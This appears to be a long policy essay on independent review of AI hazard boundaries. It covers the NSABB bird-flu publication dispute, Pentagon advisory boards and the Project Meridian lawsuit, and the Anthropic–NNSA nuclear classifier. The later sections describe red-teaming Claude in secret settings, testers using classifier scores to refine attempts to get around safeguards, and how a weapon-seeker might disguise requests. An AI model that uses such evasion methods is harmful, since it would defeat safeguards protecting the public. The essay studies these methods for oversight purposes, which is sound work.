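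The members disagreed about a scientific fact even though they had read the same manuscript and questioned the same author. More documents might not have resolved the disagreement. Nobody could test the virus on people, so the members had to judge from ferret experiments how dangerous it would be to humans, and then guess how soon someone else could use the paper.

The board's members also disagreed about the benefits of publication. The majority thought knowledge of the mutations could improve the monitoring of viruses in animals and people, and help governments decide which vaccines to stockpile. It also feared that other countries would think the United States was withholding information that could protect them, and become less willing to cooperate. The minority accepted that cooperation mattered but doubted that the mutations would be much use soon, because existing monitoring was too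 slow to detect a highly transmissible flu virus before it spread. Wild viruses might also evolve differently from those in a laboratory, so knowing the laboratory mutations could even distract people from more important ones.

An agency could not have settled all these questions by appointing better virologists. Virologists can judge whether the altered virus was dangerous, but it takes people who monitor outbreaks to judge whether health services could use the data. How much risk to accept for an uncertain benefit is partly a value judgement, and a retired judge may have as much to contribute to it as a scientist.

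The board voted unanimously on Kawaoka's paper but split over Fouchier's, with the same members voting over the same two days. This suggests that experts can agree on material a little way from the line and still disagree about material close to it, so the split is not evidence that expert judgement is arbitrary. The specialists who wrote the BioTIER questions had an easier task, because they included a question only when they reached a consensus. The board could not discard Fouchier's paper for being a hard case, and an AI model that receives a borderline question likewise has to answer it or refuse.

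One thing the board did well was to publish the vote and both sides' reasons without naming the mutations, so outsiders could learn that a third of the members thought publication dangerous, and why. JASON's two-page plutonium summary gives only a collective view, so readers cannot tell whether any of the Jasons had doubts. A cleared panel reviewing an AI filter could publish a similar account of its disagreements, which would probably tell the public more than a unanimous statement softened until everyone could sign it.

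### What changed between the votes

Several things changed between December and March, and it is hard to tell which mattered most. One was that the papers had been revised, so anyone who thought the original versions were dangerous because they left room for alarming interpretations could reasonably have changed their mind.

The board had also received new information about how H5N1 was evolving in the wild, which the majority thought made knowledge of the mutations more useful to health officials. But the information was not public, and CIDRAP News' *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* noted that the board's statement did not elaborate. The later *Findings and Recommendations* describes the new evidence only in general terms. Outsiders therefore could not check one of the main reasons for the reversal.

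The members also heard a security briefing, whose contents are still secret. On 29 March, the first day of the meeting, the government published a new policy on dual-use research. It required officials to look for dual-use risks while research was under way, not only when a paper was ready to print. The policy may have reassured some members that they would not face the same emergency repeatedly, but it did not make these two papers safer.

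Meanwhile, the plan to share the details privately had failed. CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) reports that discussions after the December recommendation had led to the conclusion that no such system could be ready quickly, if at all. The board blamed complex questions, many of them legal, but did not list them. Some of the practical difficulties are easy to guess. The people who most needed the details worked in many countries where the virus was circulating, and someone would have had to decide who qualified and trust them all to keep the details secret.

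Without restricted sharing, the December recommendation had become much less attractive, because the board had to either recommend publishing the details to everyone or leave health officials without them. The board's record does not show that this decided any votes, but it must have made withholding the details look more harmful. Both the majority and the minority urged the government to build a sharing system. They expected researchers to soon produce results that only some people should see.

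Restricting access is easier for an AI developer, which can open a filter for verified users, than for a journal, which prints the same paper for every subscriber. But somebody still has to decide which virologists to trust, including those in countries that the developer's government regards with suspicion, and neither NIH nor the board had answered that question in 2012. A reviewer who recommends keeping some knowledge for verified users should first check that a real scientist can get verified in a reasonable time, because otherwise the recommendation amounts to a ban.

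### Osterholm's complaint

Michael Osterholm, an infectious disease specialist at the University of Minnesota, was one of the six. He wrote a six-page letter to Amy Patterson, the NIH official through whom the board reported to the government, and somebody leaked it. CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) describes the letter in detail. Osterholm's research centre publishes CIDRAP News, though the outlet reported Patterson's reply just as fully.

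Osterholm alleged that NIH had chosen the agenda and speakers in a way "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". He thought officials were more interested in getting the government out of an awkward situation than in weighing risks and benefits carefully, but he did not suggest a sinister motive.

Osterholm's most serious objection concerned the experts who told the board how easily someone with limited skill and money could repeat the experiments. They did the same kind of research as Fouchier and Kawaoka, so a decision to restrict publication could have affected their own work. He wanted advice from people with the right knowledge and no such interest. He also complained that nobody who monitored H5N1 in the field had spoken to the board, even though the supposed benefit to monitoring was a main argument for publication. According to CTV News' *U.S. board urge limits on data in Dutch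 bird flu study*, he said the board received no briefing on whether existing monitoring could detect a mutating virus in time.

In his letter, Osterholm called the classified briefing one of the most "incomplete" and "useless" he had ever heard. It had not covered the risk that irresponsible scientists would repeat the work without proper safety precautions. He also revealed that Fouchier had told the meeting about a further result, not included in the paper, on the spread of the virus. Osterholm expected the board to face the same argument again when that result reached a journal. Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who had also voted against Fouchier's paper, said the letter made valid points that deserved serious discussion.

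Patterson replied on 25 April that "There was no 'right answer' towards which we sought to steer the committee," according to 660 CityNews' *No attempt to steer biosecurity board's decision on bird flu studies* (2012). NIH had sent the members a draft agenda on 21 March and had found no comment on it from Osterholm. He said he had tried to get senior influenza experts invited, but Patterson said NIH had received no suggestions from him. She pointed out that he had presented some of the supposedly missing arguments himself, and that officials from the WHO and the US Department of Agriculture had represented experts in monitoring and control.

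Patterson could not discuss the secret briefing, but many members had told her it was "thorough and helpful". Cleared listeners therefore gave opposite opinions of the same briefing, and nobody outside the room could judge who was right. Clearance let the members hear the briefing but prevented them from explaining to the public what was wrong with it.

Her reply answers the accusation of bad faith fairly well, because Osterholm had a chance to object to the agenda, even if eight days was not long to find new speakers. Her answer about conflicts of interest is weaker. She wrote that the board's own members were subject experts whom the government had chosen for their ability to give impartial advice. But a board that includes lawyers and biosafety officers has to rely on specialists for a narrow question about laboratory technique, and Osterholm's point was that these specialists had a stake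 in the answer.

NIH also had a stake, because it had paid for both studies and managed the board that was judging them. None of this shows that the twelve were wrong, or that different speakers would have changed their votes. But an agency in that position should not have sole control of the agenda, however honest its staff are. An AI developer that helped to arrange a review of its own filter would probably suggest its own engineers and the consultants who had designed the filter, so the reviewers would need the right to call other witnesses.

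Osterholm's letter came too late to affect the decision. It became public on 13 April, and by 20 April the Secretary of Health and Human Services had accepted the board's recommendations, according to NIH's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities*. Patterson did not reply to Osterholm until 25 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in early May, while *Science* was still preparing Fouchier's.

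### The dismissals of 2014

On the evening of Sunday 13 July 2014, NIH dismissed 11 of the board's 23 members by email. Begley and Morgan (2014) reported for Reuters that at least two of them had received no warning. The timing was strange because health officials had released details of a serious safety failure at a government laboratory two days earlier.

Osterholm was among those who had to leave. *Government Cracks Down on Biosecurity*, in The Scientist, reports that he told ScienceInsider he had given up trying to predict what officials did with the board. His dismissal came more than two years after his letter, which makes a connection between them less likely. The Scientist describes all 11 dismissed members as original members, so they had probably served much longer than the four-year terms in the present charter. Ordinary turnover explains reasonably well why these people were chosen,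 but not why NIH told them so abruptly. When the next group left, a senior NIH official thanked them in person at a meeting in May 2016 and gave them certificates.

Whatever the reason, the government lost many of the people who had argued over the bird flu papers just before it reopened the subject. Unlike Jasons, members of an appointed board leave when the government wants them to, so the board is easier to renew but also easier to control.

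### Advice on risky research

In October 2014 the White House began to reconsider "gain-of-function" research, in which scientists give a pathogen new or stronger abilities. It made NSABB its official adviser on how to judge proposals for such work. The board had asked for guidance on this in 2012, when it complained that the time to look for dual-use risks was early in a project, not when the manuscript was finished.

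The health department reconvened the board in 2022 to examine the resulting rules. *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*, by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, gives that group's account of the advice. According to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Department of Health and Human Services Names Rachel Levinson as Chair* (2025), the board's March 2023 report helped shape the government's new 2024 policy on dangerous pathogens.

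That policy did not take effect as planned on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order telling the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days. The Congressional Research Service (2025) thought it unclear which rules applied in the meantime. The replacement came out in July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline.

### The board in 2025 and 2026

In November 2024 the government gave the board its most recent assignment, which was to advise on how to reduce the risks from computer models and datasets that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. The board was to consider how to test what AI models can do in biology, how to share risky datasets responsibly, and how developers could check users' identities and limit misuse without obstructing legitimate work. These questions cover much of what a reviewer of hazard boundaries would need to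 know, but the board was asked to recommend methods, not to inspect any company's filter.

Rachel Levinson, a science policy specialist at Arizona State University, became the board's chair in January 2025 and said she looked forward to working with AI experts on the task. NIH's page lists no meeting after November 2024 and no report on AI. The page omits the closed session of March 2012, so the board may have held other unlisted meetings in private.

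The board would have had few people to do the work. NSABB (2022) lists 16 voting members in February 2022, and NIH's undated page now lists five. They include a biomedical engineer, a retired immunologist and a safety manager at a biotechnology company, and none has a job title that mentions AI. If the roster is current, three members make a quorum. A split vote like the one in 2012 would mean little on a board this small, because one person could change the result.

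The board's charter may also have lapsed. It was filed on 7 April 2024 and was to expire after two years unless the government renewed it, and the NIH page still shows the 2024 charter. A federal law requires the board to exist, so a lapsed charter would not abolish it, but it could stop the board from meeting until someone filed a new one.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal agencies from funding research that makes pathogens more dangerous in any of seven ways and could seriously harm society. If a project only might have such results, a new independent review body must examine it before an agency can fund it. The agencies that fund the research will set up this body. It must report publicly every year on its recommendations, leaving out sensitive details, and may audit up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers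 declared that their work did not need review.

The policy does not regulate purely computational research unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on a government list of concern. Instead, the White House science office will lead a group of officials from several agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology meet. Nextgov emphasised this monitoring in *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The group's work overlaps with the task NSABB received in 2024, but its members represent their own departments, so they are not independent reviewers, and their role under the policy is only to monitor. Cobb (2026) wrote in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that agencies had 90 days to create the new review body, so the deadline falls in the second half of October 2026.

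## Science boards whose members the Pentagon appoints

NIH removed nearly half of its biosecurity board in one evening in 2014. The Pentagon has twice gone further, emptying most of its advisory boards at once. The best known of these boards, the Defense Science Board, did much the same work as JASON. Its members read secret material, met in California in the summer and wrote reports on military technology. But the Secretary of Defense chose them and could decide not to keep them.

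### The Defense Science Board

The Pentagon created the board in 1956, four years before JASON, because a commission on government reform wanted leading scientists to look for new kinds of weapons. Eighteen of the first 25 members held their seats because of another post, such as president of the National Academy of Sciences. In later decades the board could have up to 45 members, many of them from industry. The Secretary appointed them for one to four years and had to renew each appointment annually. They usually got travel expenses but no pay, whereas Jasons earn a daily fee. Serving unpaid does not make members disinterested if they draw a salary from a weapons company, because they have far more than a day's fee at stake in the Pentagon's decisions.

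The board had two protections against this. Under its public charter, its purpose did not include advising on individual purchases, and officials could not give it work that would involve a member personally in one. Members from outside government also became temporary federal employees. WXXI News' *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries* (2026), an NPR report, explains that a criminal law bans executive branch employees from taking part in government decisions that affect their own finances, but does not apply to contractors. Board members generally have to report their investments to ethics officials, usually in confidence. Officials can waive the ban for someone whose advice they need. Jasons work through a contractor, so the ban probably doesn't cover them.

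The board formed a task force of members and outside consultants for each study. Senior officials often came on the last day of a summer study to hear the findings. The Pentagon published many of the reports.

In 1970 a task force on secrecy under Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former chairman of the board, concluded that secret technical information was unlikely to stay secret for five years and might well get out within one. It thought the Pentagon could usefully cut classified scientific information by as much as 90 per cent. Classification never fell by nearly that much, but the episode suggests that appointed advisers can tell officials things they don't want to hear. The task force's concern also applies to a hazard boundary, because withholding a fact from a model achieves little once weapon-makers can easily find it elsewhere.

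### Closed, emptied and merged

A board can be closed even if it has a charter. Congress created the Naval Research Advisory Committee in 1946, and the Navy closed it in the spring of 2019, at about the time the Pentagon dropped JASON's contract. The Navy gave no reason in its public notice. JASON now has the notice period in section 222, a protection most appointed boards lack.

In April 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the members of the Pentagon's advisory boards, including the Defense Science Board. He said the department needed fresh thinking to support its new direction, and did not accuse the boards of bad advice. Lloyd Austin, President Biden's Defense Secretary, had also removed hundreds of board members in February 2021 while he reviewed the boards, after the outgoing Trump administration had made late appointments.

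Secretaries from both parties cleared out the boards within little more than four years. Each had an understandable motive, since a new secretary may not want advice from people his predecessor picked. But members who know they can be removed this way have some reason to avoid annoying the next secretary, and the board loses people who remember its earlier work. Sponsors have dropped JASON's contracts, but they had no power to replace its members.

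On 29 January 2026 Hegseth approved a merger of the Defense Science Board and the Defense Innovation Board into the Science, Technology and Innovation Board. The innovation board was created in 2016 to bring in ideas from technology companies. Its first chairman, Eric Schmidt, was then executive chairman of Google's parent company, so these boards, too, have had conflicts of interest over AI before.

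The War Department (2026) announced the merger as a move away from "indecisive overlapping groups" that delayed results for soldiers. A Pentagon spokeswoman said in Air University's *This Week in DOW* that the old boards had "bogged down our processes and slowed ingenuity". These complaints have some merit. Two boards advising the same department on technology can easily duplicate each other's work, and a report that arrives after the Pentagon has chosen a weapon is too late to help, however independent its authors are.

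But the announcement does not name a decision that either board delayed. Advisers have no power to stop a programme, so a secretary who wants to move quickly can go ahead without them. The new board also has separate subcommittees for strategic options and for innovation, which looks similar to the old division between the two boards.

Defense One (2026) was more critical, and pointed out that the merger came while the administration was cutting research. The defence bill for 2026 would have reduced the Pentagon's support for basic research at universities by nearly 5 per cent. Research cuts are weak evidence about the quality of the new board. It is more relevant that the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 does not mention the ethical principles for AI that the innovation board had proposed and the Pentagon had adopted in 2020. The strategy instead recommends contract language allowing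 "any lawful use".

A department that wants to use AI for any lawful purpose may find a developer's restrictions inconvenient. If its secretary appoints the reviewers of those restrictions and wants them to share his priorities, they may notice overblocking more readily than underblocking. Sharing his priorities helps advisers carry out a policy, but it is a handicap when their job is to check one.

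### The scientists and the executives

The merged board's leaders are experienced insiders. Edwards (2026), in *Mitch Nikolich, James Gosler Join DOW Science, Technology & Innovation Board*, reports that it has 18 members from industry, government and research. Its chairman, Milan Nikolich, works at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. From 2018 to 2020 he was a director in the Pentagon's research and engineering organisation, which dropped JASON in 2019, though nothing public connects him with that decision.

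James Gosler, also from the same laboratory, spent more than 30 years at Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory, where he founded a programme to find weaknesses in systems. He had also sat on the old Defense Science Board, so the search for fresh thinking did not exclude all former members. Looking for ways past an AI filter takes similar thinking, though reviewing a biological boundary would also require biologists.

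Another group of advisers caused the public argument in 2026. On 30 September Hegseth announced Project Meridian, a 120-day study of the weapons the military will need over the next 10 to 20 years. He named three leaders: Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX; Palmer Luckey, a co-founder of Anduril, which makes military drones; and Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the House. The panel has 21 members, according to El Cronista's *Weapons wish list* (2026). Three watchdog groups that later sued over the panel say 19 of the members come from the private sector.

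SpaceX has won more than $8 billion in defence contracts in 2026, and the Pentagon uses the company's chatbot, Grok. The watchdogs put Anduril's contracts at about $25 billion. Drudge Retort's *Lawsuit Says Pentagon's Warfare Panel Lacks Transparency* lists the other members as executives at Oracle, a software and AI company, and at makers of autonomous ships and humanoid robots.

Digi24's *Elon Musk se întoarce la Washington*, a Romanian article relaying the *New York Times*, adds that older arms makers such as Lockheed Martin are largely absent, and that most members share Hegseth's wish for more autonomous weapons. The panel's makeup may matter as much as its members' financial interests. A former senior defence official told NPR that the panel could recommend more drones and satellites, which the two businessmen's companies build, and fewer tanks, which they don't. That advice might be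 right, but a panel with few members inclined to defend tanks is poorly placed to test it.

The Pentagon replied that MITRE, which has also managed JASON's contract, is responsible for the analysis and recommendations and applies safeguards against conflicts of interest. Another former official interviewed by NPR was fairly unconcerned, arguing that Congress can reject a panel's recommendations and that it would be much worse if a member wrote the requirement for a weapon and then bid to build it.

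Virginia Burger of the Project On Government Oversight, one of the groups that sued, said that members could fit their suggestions to products their companies were already developing, or use what they learned on the panel to get ahead of competitors. MITRE can discard a self-serving suggestion, but executives will still know what they heard on the panel. An AI executive who reviewed a rival's hazard boundary would likewise learn how the rival's filter worked, even if someone neutral wrote the report.

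### The suit over Project Meridian

On 2 November the Project On Government Oversight, Public Citizen and Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington sued the Pentagon, Hegseth and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who oversees the study. Their *Complaint* (2026) argues that Project Meridian is an advisory committee under the 1972 Act and that the Pentagon ignored the Act's rules.

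According to MeriTalk's *Watchdogs Sue Pentagon to Halt Project Meridian Until Legal Compliance*, the groups allege that the Pentagon filed no charter for the panel and published no notice of its creation. They also say it held at least two meetings without announcing them, opening them to the public or explaining in writing why they were closed, and that the panel's membership is not fairly balanced. They want the court to cancel Hegseth's memorandum, order the release of the records and stop the panel from working until it complies with the law. The Pentagon declined to comment on the case.

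Michael's organisation has shown that it can follow these rules. The Federal Register's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026) announced that the merged board would meet in Huntsville, Alabama, from 12 to 14 May, and gave the responsible official's name and telephone number. All three days were closed to the public, so obeying the Act would not necessarily have let the public hear what Musk said, but it would have produced a charter, a public record that the meetings took place and a stated reason for closing them.

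The case may depend on whether Project Meridian is legally an advisory committee. The Act covers groups that an agency establishes or uses for advice, and courts have read this narrowly when a contractor is involved. In *Food Chemical News v. Young* (1990), the federal appeals court in Washington held that the Act did not apply to an expert panel that a private organisation had set up under a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. The Pentagon's emphasis on MITRE's role fits that precedent. Federal News Network's *Pentagon sued over its Project Meridian advisory committee* (2026) quotes Scott Amey of the Project On Government Oversight, who said that the Pentagon was trying to present the panel as "some kind of contractor-like service", but that the memorandum describes something else.

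Amey seems to have the better argument on the public facts. Hegseth commissioned the study, put Michael in charge of it and announced its leaders himself, so it is hard to see the panel as MITRE's creation. The plaintiffs also cite *VoteVets Action Fund v. Department of Veterans Affairs* (2021), in which the same appeals court revived a suit over three private associates of President Trump who had informally advised the veterans department. But Hegseth told Michael to commission the work through MITRE, and a judge could give that more weight.

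This question was still undecided in late November. On 23 November Judge Amy Berman Jackson ordered the Pentagon to preserve the project's records, including emails, text messages, drafts and meeting notes. The Pentagon had said that its promise to keep them was enough. According to Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities 'Have Been Entirely Opaque,' Judge Says*, she treated this as a request for trust without verification and was particularly concerned about documents held by MITRE, because nobody had told the court how long MITRE keeps its files.

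Jackson also denied the plaintiffs' request for a preliminary injunction, but the injunction was meant to preserve records, which her order had already done. International Business Times UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026) notes that the order does not make any records public. The study can continue, and its findings are due on 28 January 2027 as a public report of up to 30 pages with classified annexes. The panel may therefore finish before the court decides whether it was legal.

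### What a charter can and cannot do

JASON's critics could not easily bring even a slow lawsuit. JASON has no charter under the Federal Advisory Committee Act and does not announce its meetings. A contractor manages it and it chooses its own members, so a court would probably not treat it as an advisory committee. Someone who suspected that a JASON panel was biased could request its report, but would have no obvious way to challenge the panel's membership.

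However, the Act mostly governs procedure. A judge can order an agency to file a charter or release records, but cannot rule on whether the advice was technically right. The Act also does not stop a secretary from dismissing a board that has followed every rule. This is a serious weakness for reviewing a hazard boundary, because a developer may revise the boundary for years, and the reviewers who objected to the first version might be gone before anyone checks the second.

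The Pentagon's defence of Project Meridian also suggests how officials could avoid both kinds of protection. They could pick a review panel's members themselves, so that it lacked JASON's independence, and have a contractor run it, so that the public rules did not apply. If the court accepts that Project Meridian falls outside the Act, an agency could use such a panel to review its own hazard boundary.

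## The nuclear filter that Anthropic built with the US government

In August 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced a filter it had built with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). The filter is a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, and is meant to separate worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. It is the best-documented case of a government's secret knowledge shaping a company's hazard boundary, and no outside adviser seems to have taken part.

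### Why Anthropic needed NNSA

An AI company can hire virologists to help it judge questions about viruses, but it can't hire a weapon designer to write down which nuclear facts a chatbot must not reveal, because the designer would be breaking the law. The Atomic Energy Act puts such facts in a separate category called Restricted Data. According to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), this category covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons that the government has not declassified, whether or not the data came from the government. New research on building these weapons is therefore "born secret", even if the researcher has never seen classified material.

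Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* describes John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who showed in 1976 how easily someone could design a nuclear weapon on paper from public information. A model trained on public text might be able to do something similar. Princeton CITP suggests that if a developer could stop a model from communicating nuclear secrets, the law might treat only the model's outputs as born secret, not the model itself. If so, a developer has a legal as well as a safety reason to want a filter.

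But Anthropic could not test properly for leaks of secrets it didn't know.

### From secret tests to a working filter

In April 2024, NNSA's own staff began the first tests by "red teaming" Claude 3 Sonnet, or trying to get dangerous answers out of it. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that they worked in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a leading model, and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic did not disclose the findings, so outsiders don't know how often Claude gave dangerous help before the filter existed or how much risk the filter removed.

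After a year of testing, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of "nuclear risk indicators", signs that a conversation may be about developing a weapon rather than about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic says NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed the company's team to receive it. The list is probably unclassified, since Anthropic used it in a commercial product and offered to help other companies do the same, but Anthropic's statement doesn't quite establish that.

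An indicator can point to a subject without containing the secret. In a hypothetical case, an official could ask a company to flag anyone who wants to buy a certain material without an export licence, and never explain what a weapon-maker would do with it.

Some of the government's judgement probably gets lost this way. If an indicator would itself reveal a secret, officials have to drop it, which leaves a gap in the filter, or replace it with something vaguer, which flags more harmless conversations. The company's engineers cannot tell which has happened. They also may not know why an item is on the list, so they will struggle to apply it to a question that NNSA did not foresee.

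Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into the classifier. They needed test conversations with known correct labels, but Anthropic had to protect its users' data and NNSA its secrets. So NNSA supplied some example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds of synthetic ones, some worrying and some harmless. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic adjusted the classifier in response and repeated the cycle.

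### What the synthetic prompts can show

Anthropic used more than 300 synthetic prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the prompts about nuclear weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct.

Anthropic's account does not give the mix of harmful and harmless prompts, but the percentages allow a rough estimate. The classifier missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts and made no other mistakes. Those misses were 3.8% of all prompts, so about 73% of the prompts (0.038 / 0.052) were harmful. A set of 300 would have contained about 220 harmful prompts, of which the classifier missed 11 or 12, and only about 80 harmless ones.

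Eighty harmless conversations are a small sample for estimating how often the classifier raises false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless conversations would still have a 45 per cent chance of making no mistakes in 80. A 1 per cent error rate matters a great deal in real use, because almost nobody is trying to build a bomb. Suppose 100,000 people talk to Claude about nuclear matters and 100 of them want help building a weapon. The classifier would flag about 95 of those 100, along with 999 innocent people, so more than nine in ten of its alarms would be false.

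Anthropic went too far in taking the test to suggest that the system would not flag legitimate education, medicine or research. It openly reported that the classifier later began to flag harmless conversations about events in the Middle East, because people following the news were asking about nuclear weapons. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classed these as harmless.

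Missed conversations are harder to study than false alarms, because nobody has a reason to check a conversation the classifier has passed. Anthropic's evidence comes from some of its own red-teamers, who sent Claude deliberately worrying prompts without knowing about the classifier, which caught them. This is encouraging, but Anthropic does not give the number of prompts, and the red-teamers may not have disguised their purpose as carefully as a real weapon-maker would. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) described a tool that can tell a scientist asking about reactors from a spy after weapons secrets, but the classifier has only the text to work from, and a competent spy would try to write like a scientist.

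The filter and the test prompts both came from NNSA's guidance, so a dangerous topic missing from the list was probably missing from the test too. The 94.8 per cent figure therefore mostly measures how faithfully Anthropic followed the guidance, and is much weaker evidence that the guidance was right. If Anthropic reused the same prompts after each round of changes, the figure overstates even how well it followed the guidance. Anthropic does not say whether it kept some prompts back for a final test.

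The 94.8 per cent detection rate also describes only the classifier, not the whole safeguard. At launch the classifier was an experimental addition that monitored an unstated percentage of Claude's traffic. If it had monitored half, it would have caught about 47 per cent of worrying conversations, though someone who kept returning to the subject would have been more likely to be noticed eventually.

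### The missing reviewer

Anthropic says it did the work with NNSA and the Energy Department's national laboratories. The laboratories belong to the same department as NNSA, so they aren't outsiders. Neither Anthropic nor the press coverage identifies anyone independent of both the company and the department who saw the criteria. NNSA has sponsored JASON and could have ordered a secret study from it, but there is no public sign that it did.

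There are good arguments for keeping the work between two partners, since an outside review would have taken more time and shown the list to more people. The partners went from the first tests to a working filter in about 16 months, which is quick for a project involving nuclear secrets. Brandon Williams, the head of NNSA, has said in FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* that the government can "no longer set the pace" in technology and cannot keep up if it takes five to seven years to buy something.

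The two partners also had somewhat different interests. NNSA had strong reason to fear underblocking, since it would share the blame if Claude helped someone build a weapon. Anthropic had more reason to fear overblocking, because it loses customers if Claude refuses to help with nuclear engineering coursework. Each partner therefore acted as a check on the other, and the filter is probably better than either would have produced alone.

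The check was weaker where the two partners' interests coincided. Both wanted a success to announce, and the Energy Department was also a customer. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) reported that Claude was available across Lawrence Livermore, a weapons laboratory with nearly 10,000 employees. When Anthropic described the larger partnership it hoped for with the department, it named the classifier as one of their past projects. Nothing suggests that anyone lowered a standard for commercial reasons, but neither partner had much reason to ask whether the list covered facts that any physics student knows, or whether all of it had to stay secret. The people most likely to notice overblocking, such as reactor engineers and arms control scholars, had no part in the published process.

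The Federation of American Scientists argues in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that nobody should accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith". Much the same applies to the classifier's published results, because nobody can check them without the prompts.

Secrecy is a good reason not to publish the list, but it hardly justifies withholding it from five physicists who already hold clearances for nuclear weapons data. Unlike Anthropic's engineers, they could have compared the list with the secrets behind it, and only five more people would have seen it. Speed is a better argument against review, though it applies mainly to the first version. NNSA and Anthropic could have put the filter into use and had it reviewed afterwards.

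### The quarrel of 2026

A two-party arrangement also depends on the parties staying on good terms. On 27 February 2026 the Trump administration ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). The dispute was about military use of Claude, not the nuclear filter. Hegseth wanted the military to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop its bans on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. He then designated the company a "supply chain risk".

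An NNSA spokesperson told the Exchange Monitor that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology (Salem 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). Trump gave agencies six months to phase the technology out. Anthropic went to court over the Defense Department's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk, and in August a judge in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). But on 25 September, Croxton (2026) reported that Anthropic had lost its legal fight to remove the designation (*Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

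It is unclear whether NNSA still helps with the classifier. Anthropic can keep running it, since it works on the company's own traffic. But NNSA's staff would have to use Claude to test new models, and the order put that kind of contact in doubt. Without their help, Anthropic would have only a list based on tests of models from 2024 and 2025, and no way to learn what to add. A reviewer with a separate contract might have been able to continue, although a president who bans a company's products can presumably stop that work too.

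### Other developers and a biological version

Anthropic promised to share its approach to the filter with the Frontier Model Forum as a blueprint that "any AI developer" could use with NNSA, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily adopt the tool. There is no clear public evidence that any has done so. The blueprint would be of little use for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and whose output Princeton CITP considers extremely difficult to filter. If other developers did receive the list of criteria, their engineers might notice mistakes in it, but they would be users of the list and not its appointed reviewers.

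There is no public biological equivalent either. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes one model released with two levels of safeguards. Fable is available to everyone and blocks some biological tasks, while Mythos has looser biological safeguards for scientists and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Outside testers contributed to the risk assessment, but Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself, and the card does not describe a government list of biological indicators like the one from NNSA.

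Part of the reason may be that no agency could easily write a biological list. Much dangerous biology is already in print, so the list would need more judgement about how much a published fact helps a weapon-maker. That kind of question split the biosecurity board over Fouchier's paper. The nuclear filter is therefore an easier case than a biological boundary, but it still had no independent review.

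### Classified testing by the Commerce Department

Like NNSA, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models in secret. CAISI, which began as the AI Safety Institute, has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since August 2024. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reported that it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The new agreements allow testing in classified environments and let experts from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

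CAISI belongs to a different department from NNSA, but its tests often cannot provide the missing third-party review because developers often give it models with their safeguards reduced or removed. Testing these models is a sensible way to find out what they know, but it cannot show where a company has drawn its boundary or whether the filter matches it.

CAISI has examined filters too. Anthropic gave testers from CAISI and its British counterpart direct access to its classifiers' scores, so they could see how the classifiers rated each attempt and refine the next one. During critical phases the testers were in touch with the company every day. They had much closer access than a summer panel would get, but their job was to find ways past the safeguards, not to judge whether the criteria behind them were right. Anthropic's description of the testing is general and does not mention the nuclear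 classifier.

As a civilian agency, CAISI could publish what it found, which was its main advantage for the public. In June 2026, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, asked it to halt its public assessments while the government carried out a new executive order on AI, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a *Wall Street Journal* report in the Hindustan Times. The White House also had CAISI take down its announcement of the May agreements. In April it had forced out the unit's new leader, a former Anthropic researcher, days after he started. Some officials attributed his removal to the feud with the company. CAISI continued to test models internally.

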